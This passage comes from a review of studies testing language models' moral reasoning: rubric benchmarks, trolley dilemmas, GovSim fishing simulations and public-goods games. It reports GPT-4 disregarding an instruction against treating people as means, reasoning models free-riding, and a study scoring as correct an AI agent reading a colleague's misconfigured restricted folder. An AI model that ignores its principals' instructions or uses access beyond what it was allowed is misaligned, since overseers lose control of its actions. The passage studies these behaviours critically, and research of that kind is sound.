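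InstructGPT also did poorly on the individual steps. On questions about the purpose of the rule, its F1 score was 36.6, below the 41.5 expected from guessing. This step is the most distinctively contractualist, because an exception is easier to justify to the people waiting when it respects the queue's purpose. The chain's questions may have helped mainly by raising the possibility of an exception. In 79 percent of its explanations for verdicts given without the chain, InstructGPT cited the literal rule and ignored the new circumstances.

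### Raising the stakes

A better way to learn about a model's method is to change one feature of a case and see whether the model's answer changes as a person's would. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) varied the stakes and compared the answers of 200 people and three models.

In one story, ten patients are waiting in line to see a doctor, and the first is not the most seriously ill. Their symptoms are mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and moderate to severe in the high-stakes version. The difference in severity between the first patient and the sickest is the same in both. In the other story, a stranger offers a man named Hank money to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. The offer is $50,000 in the low-stakes version and $5 million in the high-stakes version. Only the second story concerns agreement, because the doctor could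 break the queueing rule simply to prevent more harm.

Participants rated both following and breaking the rule on a scale from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). The table gives the average ratings, first for low stakes and then for high stakes.

| | Treat first in line | Treat someone else first | Turn the stranger away | Accept the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.4 → 5.3 |
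| GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 6.0 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

As the theory predicts, people became less committed to the rule as the stakes rose. GPT-4 came closest to this pattern, but its answers were inconsistent. It rated treating a sicker patient more favourably when the stakes were high, yet when asked whom the doctor should treat first, it always chose the first patient in line. GPT-3.5 often gave no rating for the doctor, and none of the changes in its responses were statistically significant.

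Mixtral's approval of Hank's accepting the money rose by 1.6 points, more than people's did. This looks like virtual bargaining, but Mixtral probably did not imagine what the neighbours would accept. Wu and colleagues also asked how much each neighbour should get if Hank accepted. At high stakes, many people suggested sharing half of the money among the neighbours, as one would expect from a negotiation. Mixtral almost always gave them nothing, which the neighbours would seem to have little reason to accept.

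The ratings from GPT-4 and Mixtral also varied less than people's. GPT-4 gave a 7 every time it rated turning the stranger away, while human ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a similar tendency in the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare: larger models' answers closely match people's average preferences but show almost no variation. A model's answers can therefore match the majority's without reflecting how divided people are.

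### Compromises between groups

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared utilitarian and bargaining methods directly. Participants read about three health proposals, each of which would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, and chose the best compromise. The utilitarian method adds up the benefits, while the bargaining method multiplies them, as in the Nash solution. If b is the size of a group and u its benefit from a proposal, the two scores are

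utilitarian score = Σ b × u  
bargaining score = Π uᵇ

where Σ means adding across groups and Π means multiplying. Suppose one proposal shortens the wait for an appointment by 60, 60 and 2 days for the three groups, and another shortens it by 30 days for each. With equal groups, the first has the larger sum, 122 against 90. The second has the larger product, 27,000 against 7,200, because multiplication penalizes leaving one group with almost nothing.

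When the methods disagreed, 54 percent of people's choices matched the product and 17 percent matched the sum. With charts, between 67 and 76 percent matched the product, even when the chart displayed the sum as an area. Without charts, people had trouble with the numbers. When both methods favoured the same proposal, they chose it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

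GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did when the two methods disagreed. However, in the main set of cases where the methods agreed, it chose the proposal that both favoured no more often than chance, except when the prompt described how to calculate the product. It did better on a second set with more varied numbers. If GPT-4 had been calculating either score, the cases of agreement should have been the easiest, so something else probably influenced its choices. If Moore and colleagues had tested only the cases of disagreement, they could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4 shares people's preference for bargaining solutions.

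The product is also only one way to make contractualism precise. Strictly comparing individual complaints would give special weight to the group with the most to complain about. That is closer to a third method, which maximizes the benefit of the worst-off group. Participants preferred the product to that method as well.

### Newer models

The models in these comparisons are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest newer experiment, which tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 240 cases about AI agents. It has no human verdicts, so it can't show how current models compare with people. The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, according to mutual benefit. The agent should break a rule in the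 120 "hard" cases and follow it in the 120 "easy" ones.

In one hard case, a research assistant program needs a single data point to secure a $1 million grant. The data point is in a colleague's restricted folder, which a misconfiguration has left readable, and the colleague can't be reached. In the corresponding easy case, using confidential genetic data would save the program's user about fifteen minutes. Models prompted to apply simple rules gave few correct answers on the hard cases. Models prompted to simulate a negotiation scored almost perfectly on both hard and easy cases, but wrote the most text. Models allowed to choose between these methods fell in between on both accuracy and length.

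This shows that the models can follow instructions to bargain on other people's behalf. But in the bargaining prompt, the researchers told the models to treat whatever the parties would agree to as the moral answer and to disregard other ideas about rights, and they marked the answers by nearly the same standard. Adding up benefits and harms would also lead to the right answer in many of these cases, since the hard ones combine large gains with small harms. A high score therefore does not show whether a model bargained or made a utilitarian calculation.

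The prompt also does not represent Scanlon's test, because it included an instruction to assume that the decision need not set a precedent. The colleague could gain from this intrusion and still have a strong objection to a principle that lets software open restricted files whenever it predicts that the owner would consent.

### Agreement with people as a standard

Agreement with the majority can be a misleading measure of whether a model universalizes, as the fishing experiment shows. In that experiment, 55 percent of participants approved in all six versions of the story, so approval was the majority verdict in each. A model could therefore have matched the majority perfectly by always approving, without universalizing at all, and one that universalized correctly would have disagreed with the majority whenever the number of interested people was large enough to destroy the fish.

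People can also be wrong, and they may be judging something other than what a moral theory tests. Most participants condemned John's use of the motor oil when others wanted it too, although his plan passes the check for a contradiction in conception on Korsgaard's practical reading. A model instructed to apply that check should disagree with them. The participants in most of these studies also lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may think differently about queues or property.

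Changing the facts that a test depends on gives better evidence. Suppose eight people want to use the new hook. In one version of the story, the fish die out once seven people use the hook, and in another they are safe with up to ten users. A model that universalizes should object in the first version and approve in the second, whatever most people say. Researchers would need to write new stories, because a recent model's training text may well include the published ones and their explanation.

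## Applying a named moral theory on request

Researchers can name a moral theory, ask a model to apply it and grade the answer by that theory rather than by majority opinion, though few have done so. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and only 13 examined whether a prompt can steer a model towards a different moral outlook.

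To apply a moral theory, a model has to know what the theory claims, list the considerations it makes relevant in a particular case, and derive a verdict from them. A model can complete the first two steps and still fail at the third. For example, a model asked about Jones in the transmitter room could correctly explain that Scanlon compares complaints person by person, describe Jones's pain and each viewer's disappointment, and then conclude that Jones should wait because so many people are watching. A grader who gave credit for each correct statement would rate this answer highly.

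### Knowing a theory's arguments

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, mainly tested the first of these abilities. They had a language model extract arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics (the view that judges actions by the character they express). Expert review removed about a third of the arguments. The tested models then saw either an argument's premises or its conclusion and had to supply the other.

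One argument concerns a machine that would give people endless pleasure but cut them off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. But refusing is not irrational, because friendship and knowledge are valuable apart from the pleasure they bring. The model should conclude that pleasure is not the only thing valuable in itself.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1. The score was again F1, which here combines precision, the share of the model's claims that match the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer that the model found. The low scores partly reflect the format of the answers. The researchers had told the models to list every conclusion that the premises supported, but each reference answer contained only one. A model that listed four conclusions, including the right one, would have a recall of 1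 and a precision of 0.25, so its F1 would be

2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.4.

Kierans and colleagues therefore tried other formats on five models. Telling a model how many premises to find helped most. Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 in its best format, but these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose that format after seeing the results. When they used one improved format for every model, the average rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. No human experts have taken the test, so it is hard to say how good these scores are.

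When asked for conclusions, the models did about as well without the encyclopedia passage as with it, and sometimes better. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models had already learned these standard arguments, although a model could also have worked out a conclusion from the given premises. Neither explanation would show that a model can apply a theory to a new case, which is why the researchers call the test a proxy. They left contractualism for future work, so the results provide no evidence about whether models can apply Scanlon's theory.

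### How MoReBench-Theory works

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes the most direct test of applying a theory to new cases, MoReBench-Theory. The paper's main set of 1,000 dilemmas names no theory. MoReBench-Theory is a separate set of 150 scenarios, thirty for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism. For each theory, ten scenarios involve a person who wants advice, and ten involve an AI system that has to decide for itself. The researchers adapted the other ten from sources such as published case studies and ethics debates.

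In the prompt, the researchers name the theory, define it in a paragraph, describe the scenario and ask for reasoning and a decision. A model therefore does not need to recall Scanlon's theory, but it has to follow the researchers' version of it. Their definition of contractualism rules out adding complaints together, which fits Scanlon's original view better than his revised one. Their definition of Kantian ethics is much broader than the universal-law test and includes treating people as ends in themselves, respecting their rights, obeying the law, developing one's talents and promoting other people's happiness. A model could satisfy much of a Kantian rubric by discussing respect and duty, without stating a maxim.

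A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for grading a response. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, about two thirds of whom had doctorates, to write the rubrics. For each scenario, one expert wrote at least twenty criteria and weighted each from +3 (critically important) to −3 (a critical error). Each criterion had to cover a single point specific to that scenario, so that a grader could answer yes or no. A second expert then revised the list. The experts followed the definition of the theory for MoReBench-Theory and tried to favour no theory for the main benchmark.

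The one complete rubric the paper prints is theory-neutral. It concerns the leader of a Himalayan expedition whose strongest climber is showing early signs of altitude sickness. If the team turns back, it will lose data that could help doctors treat hypoxia, a lack of oxygen in the body. A response earns 3 points for explaining that turning back could jeopardize a treatment that might save several lives, and loses 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct. Under a contractualist rubric, a response should earn no credit for citing the number of lives, though it could earn credit for citing a single patient's complaint about turning back.

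The score is the share of the total weight that a response handles correctly:

score = 100 × (weights handled correctly) ÷ (sum of all weights),

where the minus signs are ignored. A response handles a positive criterion correctly by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it. The equation printed in the paper would run from −1 to 1, but the researchers' description and their results fit this version.

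Suppose a contractualist rubric for the Himalayan case had only four criteria:

- It states a principle that would permit the team to climb on (+2).
- It identifies Alex's complaint about being put in danger (+3).
- It compares this with the strongest complaint that any other individual has (+3).
- It adds up the benefits to future patients (−2).

The weights sum to 10. A response that states the principle and Alex's complaint, but then adds up the benefits instead of comparing complaints, scores 50 out of 100. The same response without the addition scores 70, even though it still lacks the comparison that a contractualist verdict depends on. An empty response would score 20 because it doesn't add up the benefits.

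A single step matters even less in a rubric of realistic length. Rubrics in the main benchmark average 23 criteria, with weights totaling about 52, so a criterion weighted +3 is worth less than 6 points out of 100. If only one such criterion covered the comparison of complaints, or the search for a contradiction, a response could skip that step and still score 94, on a scale where blank responses would average about 10.

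A language model, called the judge, decides whether another model's response meets each criterion. Chiu and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b because it was nearly as accurate as the best judge they tested and cost about an eightieth as much. They checked it against human labels for 7,176 response-criterion pairs. Its F1 score was 77.2 out of 100, slightly above the 74.9 they report for a human expert. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a person, though neither is very reliable on a single criterion. Random mistakes should mostly average out over thirty rubrics, but scores would still be biased if the judge tended to accept theoretical vocabulary in place of the reasoning. The check also used only the main benchmark, so it is unclear how well the judge recognises a correct contractualist comparison.

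### Scores under the five theories

The researchers tested fourteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They graded each model's reasoning trace and final answer separately. The table gives the average across models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets.

| Theory | Reasoning traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 (44.6–75.4) | 77.4 (70.4–81.3) |
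| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 (33.3–79.0) | 76.0 (66.4–81.8) |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 (41.3–72.0) | 73.1 (62.9–79.4) |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 (27.9–74.7) | 73.5 (63.6–78.5) |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 (27.3–72.2) | 68.8 (55.0–78.3) |

The reasoning traces scored significantly higher for Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism than for virtue ethics and contractarianism. Chiu and colleagues report no significant difference between the top two theories, or between contractualism and any other theory. They suggest that Kantian and utilitarian ideas may be more common in academic writing, or that training on human preferences may favour them. A bias towards consequentialism alone would not explain why the models did about as well with Kantian deontology.

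In final answers, all fourteen models scored lower on both contractarianism and contractualism than on Kantian deontology, and the analysis took account of differences between models. But each theory had its own scenarios and rubrics, so the lower scores do not establish that models understand those two theories less well. If the contractarian scenarios were harder, or the experts who wrote their rubrics were stricter, every model would do worse on them regardless of how well it understood Gauthier. Giving all five theories the same thirty scenarios would remove the first of these explanations. The Kantian definition was also broad, which may have made its criteria easier to meet.

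The wide range for contractualism in the traces, from 41.3 to 72.0, is also misleading. Google's three Gemini models had the three lowest scores, and without them the range would start at 63.6. The researchers could grade only summaries of Gemini's traces, and these often read like progress reports. In one, about an AI chess tutor in the main benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it was examining deontology and utilitarianism but did not work through either. Its contractualist score was 41.3 for the traces but 72.6 for the final answers, which is close to the average for all the models. The final answers are a better guide to what a model can do on request, although they too may omit some of its reasoning.

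Even these scores combine listing considerations with using them. Chiu and colleagues break down the results only for the main benchmark, where final answers satisfied 69 percent of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations and 65 percent of those for integrating them. The difference is small, and a response can meet many of the integration criteria by mentioning a further consequence. In the Himalayan rubric, for example, a response meets one of them by considering that the team's grant funding would be in jeopardy. A score of 73 for contractualism therefore shows that models usually produce much of what a philosopher expects in a contractualist answer, but not how often their verdicts follow from the comparison of complaints.

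### Whether the rubrics are too demanding

The scores might also underestimate the models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the main benchmark has this flaw because nobody writing an open-ended answer includes every consideration they would accept as relevant. They instead gave models the same task as the philosophers, writing a rubric for each dilemma. GPT-oss-120b then judged whether the model's rubric made the same underlying point as each human criterion.

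On 100 dilemmas, rubrics written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the human criteria by weight. The same models' open-ended answers scored only 68 to 72. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify far more of what matters in these cases than they include in their answers.

But much smaller models did almost as well. Rubrics by four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters captured 81.2 to 86.2 percent of the human criteria, and two of the four beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small models were well behind in open-ended answers, with scores of 54 to 58. Perhaps even small models know nearly everything that philosophers consider relevant to these dilemmas. Or perhaps the measure is too generous, since a vague item about the interests of everyone affected could count as a match for several specific criteria. One test would be to compare a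 model's rubric for one dilemma with the human criteria for an unrelated one. If the rubric still captured a high percentage, the original result would be little evidence that the model knows what is relevant to a particular dilemma.

On either explanation, the result concerns listing considerations. Zhu and Lazar distinguish the knowledge that goes into a rubric from the ability to organize an answer. A model's rubric can also miss important points. In one dilemma, a music journalist considers writing about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The philosopher's rubric included the point that the other members may be blameless and should not suffer for what he did. GPT-5.4's rubric had no equivalent point, although a contractualist would need to consider this kind of individual complaint.

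Zhu and Lazar also argue that the wording of a criterion affects whether an answer is judged to meet it. They found 5,181 pairs of human-written and model-written criteria that made the same or nearly the same point, and graded the same answers by both. The answers met 81.4 percent of the human-written criteria and 89.4 percent of the model-written ones. One human-written criterion required an answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room is a suitable and humane place for a German shepherd. The judge rejected an answer under this criterion but accepted the same answer under a model-written one about the dog's welfare and whether the room was suitable.

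The human-written criteria also often broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good responses would contain, not one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its suggested revisions. Together they rewrote 44 percent of the criteria. The average score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

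The figure of 44 percent depends heavily on the judge. Zhu and Lazar compared three judges, of which GPT-5.4 was the strictest. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, all three agreed that a criterion was too narrow in only 23.8 percent of cases. The human rubrics still did worse than any model's rubrics under all three judges, so the complaint has some basis. But when a language model judges what "most good responses" contain, its standard probably resembles what language models usually write. If so, a criterion that requires a relevant point models tend to miss is especially likely to be judged too narrow, and rewriting it will raise the models' scores whether or not their responses should have included that point.

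The revised criteria are also very easy to meet. On the ones that were rewritten, five models' scores rose from 52–59 to 94–97. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, ended with an overall score of 89.0, just below Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. A test that nearly every answer passes does little to distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning.

A comparison with people would help show how demanding the original rubrics were. Zhu and Lazar regret that there is none for open-ended answers, but Chiu and colleagues had collected a partial one. To check their rubrics, they had expert philosophers write arguments of about 500 words on thirty of the dilemmas. The arguments intended to be high quality averaged 0.53, and a second set defending the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. If these figures are on the same scale as the models' scores, the philosophers averaged about 54 out of 100, while the models'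 final answers averaged 72. The models wrote more, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion. Still, a score of 70 on the main benchmark does not look like evidence of poor moral reasoning by human standards.

The reanalysis did not use MoReBench-Theory, so it does not settle how to interpret the results for Kant and Scanlon. A rule against favouring one line of argument would also have a different effect there, because responses that apply contractualism well should share a line of argument. One of the rewritten criteria was originally about the bad precedent that a patient would set by making a habit of ignoring a therapist's advice. The revised version is about the significance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. This may be an improvement in a theory-neutral rubric, but in a test of universalization it would remove the step of imagining the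 act as a general practice.

### Following a theory to its verdict

In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) wanted to know whether a legislature could rely on a model to apply principles that the model did not favour by default. They gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas and graded only the verdicts. Most of the dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem. In the basic version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

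The models answered each dilemma many times, with and without a moral instruction. Under the deontological instruction, modelled on German constitutional law, human dignity was absolute, nobody could be treated as a mere means, and the number of lives saved was irrelevant. A utilitarian instruction was to save as many lives as possible, and a third was to weigh dignity against the number of lives. The table shows how often GPT-4 and the newer o3-mini sacrificed the smaller group to save the larger one.

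| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Treat dignity as absolute | 70.2% | 13.4% |
| Weigh dignity against lives | 88.9% | 72.6% |
| Save the most lives | 87.1% | 81.8% |

GPT-4 largely ignored the deontological instruction, o3-mini mostly followed it, and GPT-3.5 refused to choose in 69 percent of its answers. o3-mini was trained to reason before answering, which may explain why it did better than GPT-4, but the two models also differ in other ways. When told to weigh dignity against lives, o3-mini chose almost as it did with no instruction. This is harder to interpret as a failure, because someone who gives dignity some weight may still decide to save the larger group in most of these cases.

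o3-mini's obedience to the deontological instruction is weaker evidence of moral reasoning than it first appears. The researchers had told it that numbers were irrelevant and that no balancing was allowed, which comes close to telling it the answer. They also counted every decision to intervene as utilitarian, so a model that simply never intervened would have looked like a perfect deontologist. Cases in which a non-consequentialist theory requires action would separate the two. In the transmitter room, for instance, a contractualist has to interrupt the broadcast.

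In individual dilemmas, GPT-4 under the deontological instruction always diverted the trolley but never pushed a man off a footbridge to stop one. The ban on using people as a means may have had little influence on the footbridge answers, because GPT-4 rarely pushed the man without an instruction either. Its answers to the two cases are still consistent with that ban, though the instruction also ruled out counting lives. Pushing the man uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the death of the person on the side track does nothing to save the five. Many people judge the two cases differently for this reason.

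GPT-4 then failed on the case where the principle applies most clearly. A surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy woman, who is in hospital for routine tests, and giving them her organs. GPT-4 consistently chose to kill her, even though the researchers had instructed it in the prompt that nobody may be treated as a mere means. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain the failure.

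## Universalization prompts in simulated resource dilemmas

GPT-4's approval of the surgeon's killing had no consequences, but in a simulation each choice changes the situation the model faces next. Researchers can therefore observe a model's actions over many rounds as well as its moral judgments. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built such a simulation, GovSim, in *Cooperate or Collapse* and tested whether a prompt based on universalization would improve the models' conduct.

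### How GovSim works

Five agents, all run by the same language model, play fishermen who share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The catches then become public, the agents discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the fishing ends. A run lasts at most twelve months.

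If the stock is S and the agents together catch C, the next month starts with

2 × (S − C) tons, or 100 tons if that is less.

The stock does not shrink as long as the agents catch no more than half of it. From a full lake they can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, and each ends the year with 120 tons. If each takes 12 instead, they leave 40 tons, which grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons, but the lake holds 40, so each ends up with a total of 32 tons. If each takes 20 in the first month, they empty the lake.

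Piatti and colleagues told each agent to maximize its income over many months and tried not to encourage cooperation or greed. They also wrote two other stories with the same arithmetic, one about shepherds on a shared pasture and one about factory owners who pollute a river.

Most of the fifteen models exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6. Success depended heavily on the story. GPT-4-turbo survived all five fishing runs, but only one of the river runs and none of the pasture runs. A model that had worked out the sustainable harvest and kept to it would have done equally well in all three. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the other two stories are harder because the agents must track two quantities, such as sheep and grass.

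The researchers also removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived more than a tenth of their runs, and agents who could not talk overused the resource by 22 percent. When agents could talk, they settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one in most conversations. Their restraint came at least partly from bargaining, without any instruction to universalize.

### Adding the universalization prompt

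Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents failed because they did not foresee what would happen if everyone was greedy. So they added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone caught more than a certain number of tons, there would be fewer fish next month. The paper defines this number as the most the whole group can take, which is 50 tons from a full lake. But the sentence is useful only if it gives each agent's share, and the version printed for the river story does give 10 per factory owner.

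The added sentence increased survival by an average of four months, excluding two cases in which a model already survived the full year without it. The table shows the average number of months survived without the sentence, then with it.

| | Fishing | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1 → 5.8 | 1 → 8.2 |
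| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |

The improvement did not always carry over between stories. Llama-3-70B went from immediate collapse to perfect survival in two stories. In the pasture story, it still exhausted the pasture in the first month of every run, even though its agents had received the same information about grass.

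### The 2025 reproduction

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishing story with eight of the original models, three times in each condition. They confirmed that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survive without the extra sentence, and that it helps several weaker models. With it, GPT-3.5 lasted 12 months instead of 1, and Llama-3-8B lasted 12 instead of 2, but two Llama-2 models still collapsed in the first month. They did not rerun the pasture and river stories, where the sentence had helped some models much less.

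Among the newer models tested, DeepSeek-V3 survived the full year without help, while GPT-4o-mini went from 1 month to 12 with the added sentence. Translating the instructions into Japanese made little difference, but changing the story had a large effect. In a new version, the agents share a house and have to remove rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. The researchers describe this as mathematically equivalent to the fishing story, but most models that had failed at fishing now lasted all twelve months without the extra sentence. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with household chores, but they never discussed this when fishing. Familiarity with chores may explain this success better than an ability to universalize.

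Universalization appeared unprompted in one conversation, from a run that mixed two models. A GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons. A DeepSeek-V3 agent replied that the lake would not recover if they all started increasing their catches, and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the group survived in all three runs. With four GPT-4-turbo agents in place of the DeepSeek-V3 agents, it lasted less than four months on average.

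### Whether the number explains the improvement

Someone who asks "What if everybody did that?" has to imagine the result herself. In GovSim, the researchers worked out the result beforehand and gave it to the agents as a number, which an agent could treat as a quota without thinking about everyone else. Even an agent that did think about everyone else would be predicting what would happen to the lake rather than applying Kant's test.

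GPT-4o's catches fit the quota explanation. Its fishing agents already survived every run without the added sentence, taking an average of 5.9 tons a month each. Adding the sentence raised their average to 9.8 tons, almost up to the limit. GPT-4o-mini's agents in the reproduction averaged exactly 10 tons a month. These catches don't rule out universalization, because an agent that universalized and also wanted to maximize its income would choose 10 tons too.

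Piatti and colleagues also gave the models 150 separate problems that asked them to calculate the sustainable catch, assuming that everyone took the same amount. Accuracy on these problems accounted for 76 percent of the variation in survival time between models. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so the correlation does not prove that arithmetic was the obstacle, but it makes it likely that the improvement came partly from giving the models the answer.

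A controlled experiment could separate the number from the reasoning by giving different groups of agents different sentences:

- The lake can lose 50 tons this month without shrinking.
- Before you choose, consider what would happen if everyone caught as much as you plan to.
- Both of these sentences.
- An irrelevant sentence of similar length.

If the total alone helped as much as the original sentence, agents could improve without being prompted to universalize. Agents would have to work out the consequences themselves for the question alone to help. Researchers should also test each model's arithmetic, since a model might universalize and still get the sum wrong.

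Another useful variation would keep the original wording but raise the number to 15 tons. The prompt would still be true, since there will be fewer fish next month if everyone catches more than 15 tons. But five agents who treat 15 tons as a quota will empty the lake in the second month, while agents who work out what happens when everyone takes 15 tons will catch less.

Two studies from 2026 cover parts of this design. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim on Qwen3.5-35B with no conversation. Agents that simply thought about the situation and acted lasted 26.5 percent of the twelve rounds on average, or just over three rounds. When the researchers had agents first determine whether they were all drawing on the same resource and whether they had to divide it up, average survival rose to 85.2 percent. The researchers used the same instructions for a cooking game,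 so these could not have contained the sustainable catch. Models can therefore improve greatly without being given that number. However, the researchers gave agents a method of coordination, telling them to share out a contested resource, and did not ask them what would happen if everyone acted alike. Agreeing to share is also not enough. When the researchers removed the step about whether the agents drew on the same resource, the agents divided up the full stock instead of the sustainable harvest, and survival fell to 58.1 percent.

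The irrelevant sentence is needed because almost any social language may affect the result. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements about how well agents thought of one another and how much they trusted or deferred to one another. In ten of twelve comparisons with three agents, groups with positive relations managed the lake clearly better than groups with negative ones. Compared with no statement, positive relations helped some models and harmed others. Even a statement that all relations were neutral changed the results.

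### Restraint and self-interest

Even if a universalization question led agents to take less, this would not show that they did so for moral reasons, because an agent that cares only about its own long-term income also has a reason to preserve the lake.

In the fishing experiment by Levine and colleagues, John knows that nobody else will use the new hook. A similar setup could show whether an agent universalizes or considers only what will actually happen. Suppose the agent knows that the other four would like to catch more but will take only 5 tons each, whatever it does. It can then catch 30 tons without reducing the lake's fish stock. An agent that considers only what will actually happen has no reason to stop at 10 tons, but one that universalizes must consider what would happen if all five felt free to take 30, which would empty the lake of fish.

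GovSim also uses the conditions in which equal shares are easiest to defend, since all the agents have the same power and the lake can support everyone. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) found that four equally powerful agents kept a shared fund near its maximum, while unequal power led to earlier and more frequent collapse. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) includes a fishery where fishing alone cannot support all five agents. The agents could write and vote on laws, and they readily drafted laws that would remove members of the group but almost never passed them. Universalization is little help here, because if everyone takes an equal share, nobody has enough. Scanlon's comparison of individual objections addresses the problem more directly, although a vote does not carry out that comparison.

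### Free-riding by reasoning models

Public goods games separate self-interest from the common good more sharply. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play one for fifteen rounds. Each agent receives 20 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Before any rewards or punishments, its payoff is

(20 − its contribution) + 1.6 × (total contributions) ÷ (number of group members).

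If all seven are in one group and contribute everything, each receives 32 tokens. If one keeps its tokens while the other six contribute everything, it receives about 47 and they receive about 27. But if everyone reasons like the free rider and keeps its tokens, each has 20. Ewing's man who skips his income tax is in the same position as the free rider.

In every round, the agents could join either a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another or a group whose members could not. They could not talk, and the researchers gave them no goal. The researchers defined free-riding as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Agents run by four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, contributed 5.4 on average and free-rode in 69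 percent of its decisions. For o1-preview, the figures were 9.2 tokens and 51 percent. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast across six economic games.

The results for o3-mini complicate the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Over the same settings, its free-riding rate fell from 7 percent to 0, then rose to 30 percent. The researchers ran the high setting and o1-preview only once each because of the cost. The conventional and reasoning models also differed in ways other than reasoning training, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect.

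The agents' explanations also give reason not to treat cooperation as good moral reasoning. In one published example, o1-mini's explanation is that contributing nothing will maximize its own payoff. In another, Llama-3.3-70B's explanation is that contributing 20 tokens will maximize the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. That inference is wrong, because a token contributed to a group of seven returns only about 0.23 tokens to the giver. Llama's explanation also mentions the hope of rewards from the others, which might have made up the difference. Neither explanation addresses what would happen if everyone contributed nothing.

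Predicting what others will do differs from imagining that everyone acts as one does, and it can weaken restraint. In GovSim, Yuan and colleagues had agents predict one another's behaviour using three methods. Two improved survival, but agents using the third lasted only 16.4 percent of the rounds, less than agents that made no explicit predictions. If an agent expects the others to take a lot, it has a reason to take its own share first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test a universalization prompt, so it remains unclear whether one would shift a reasoning model from predicting free riding to reasoning about what would happen if everyone did it.

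### Fukui's measures of moral reasoning

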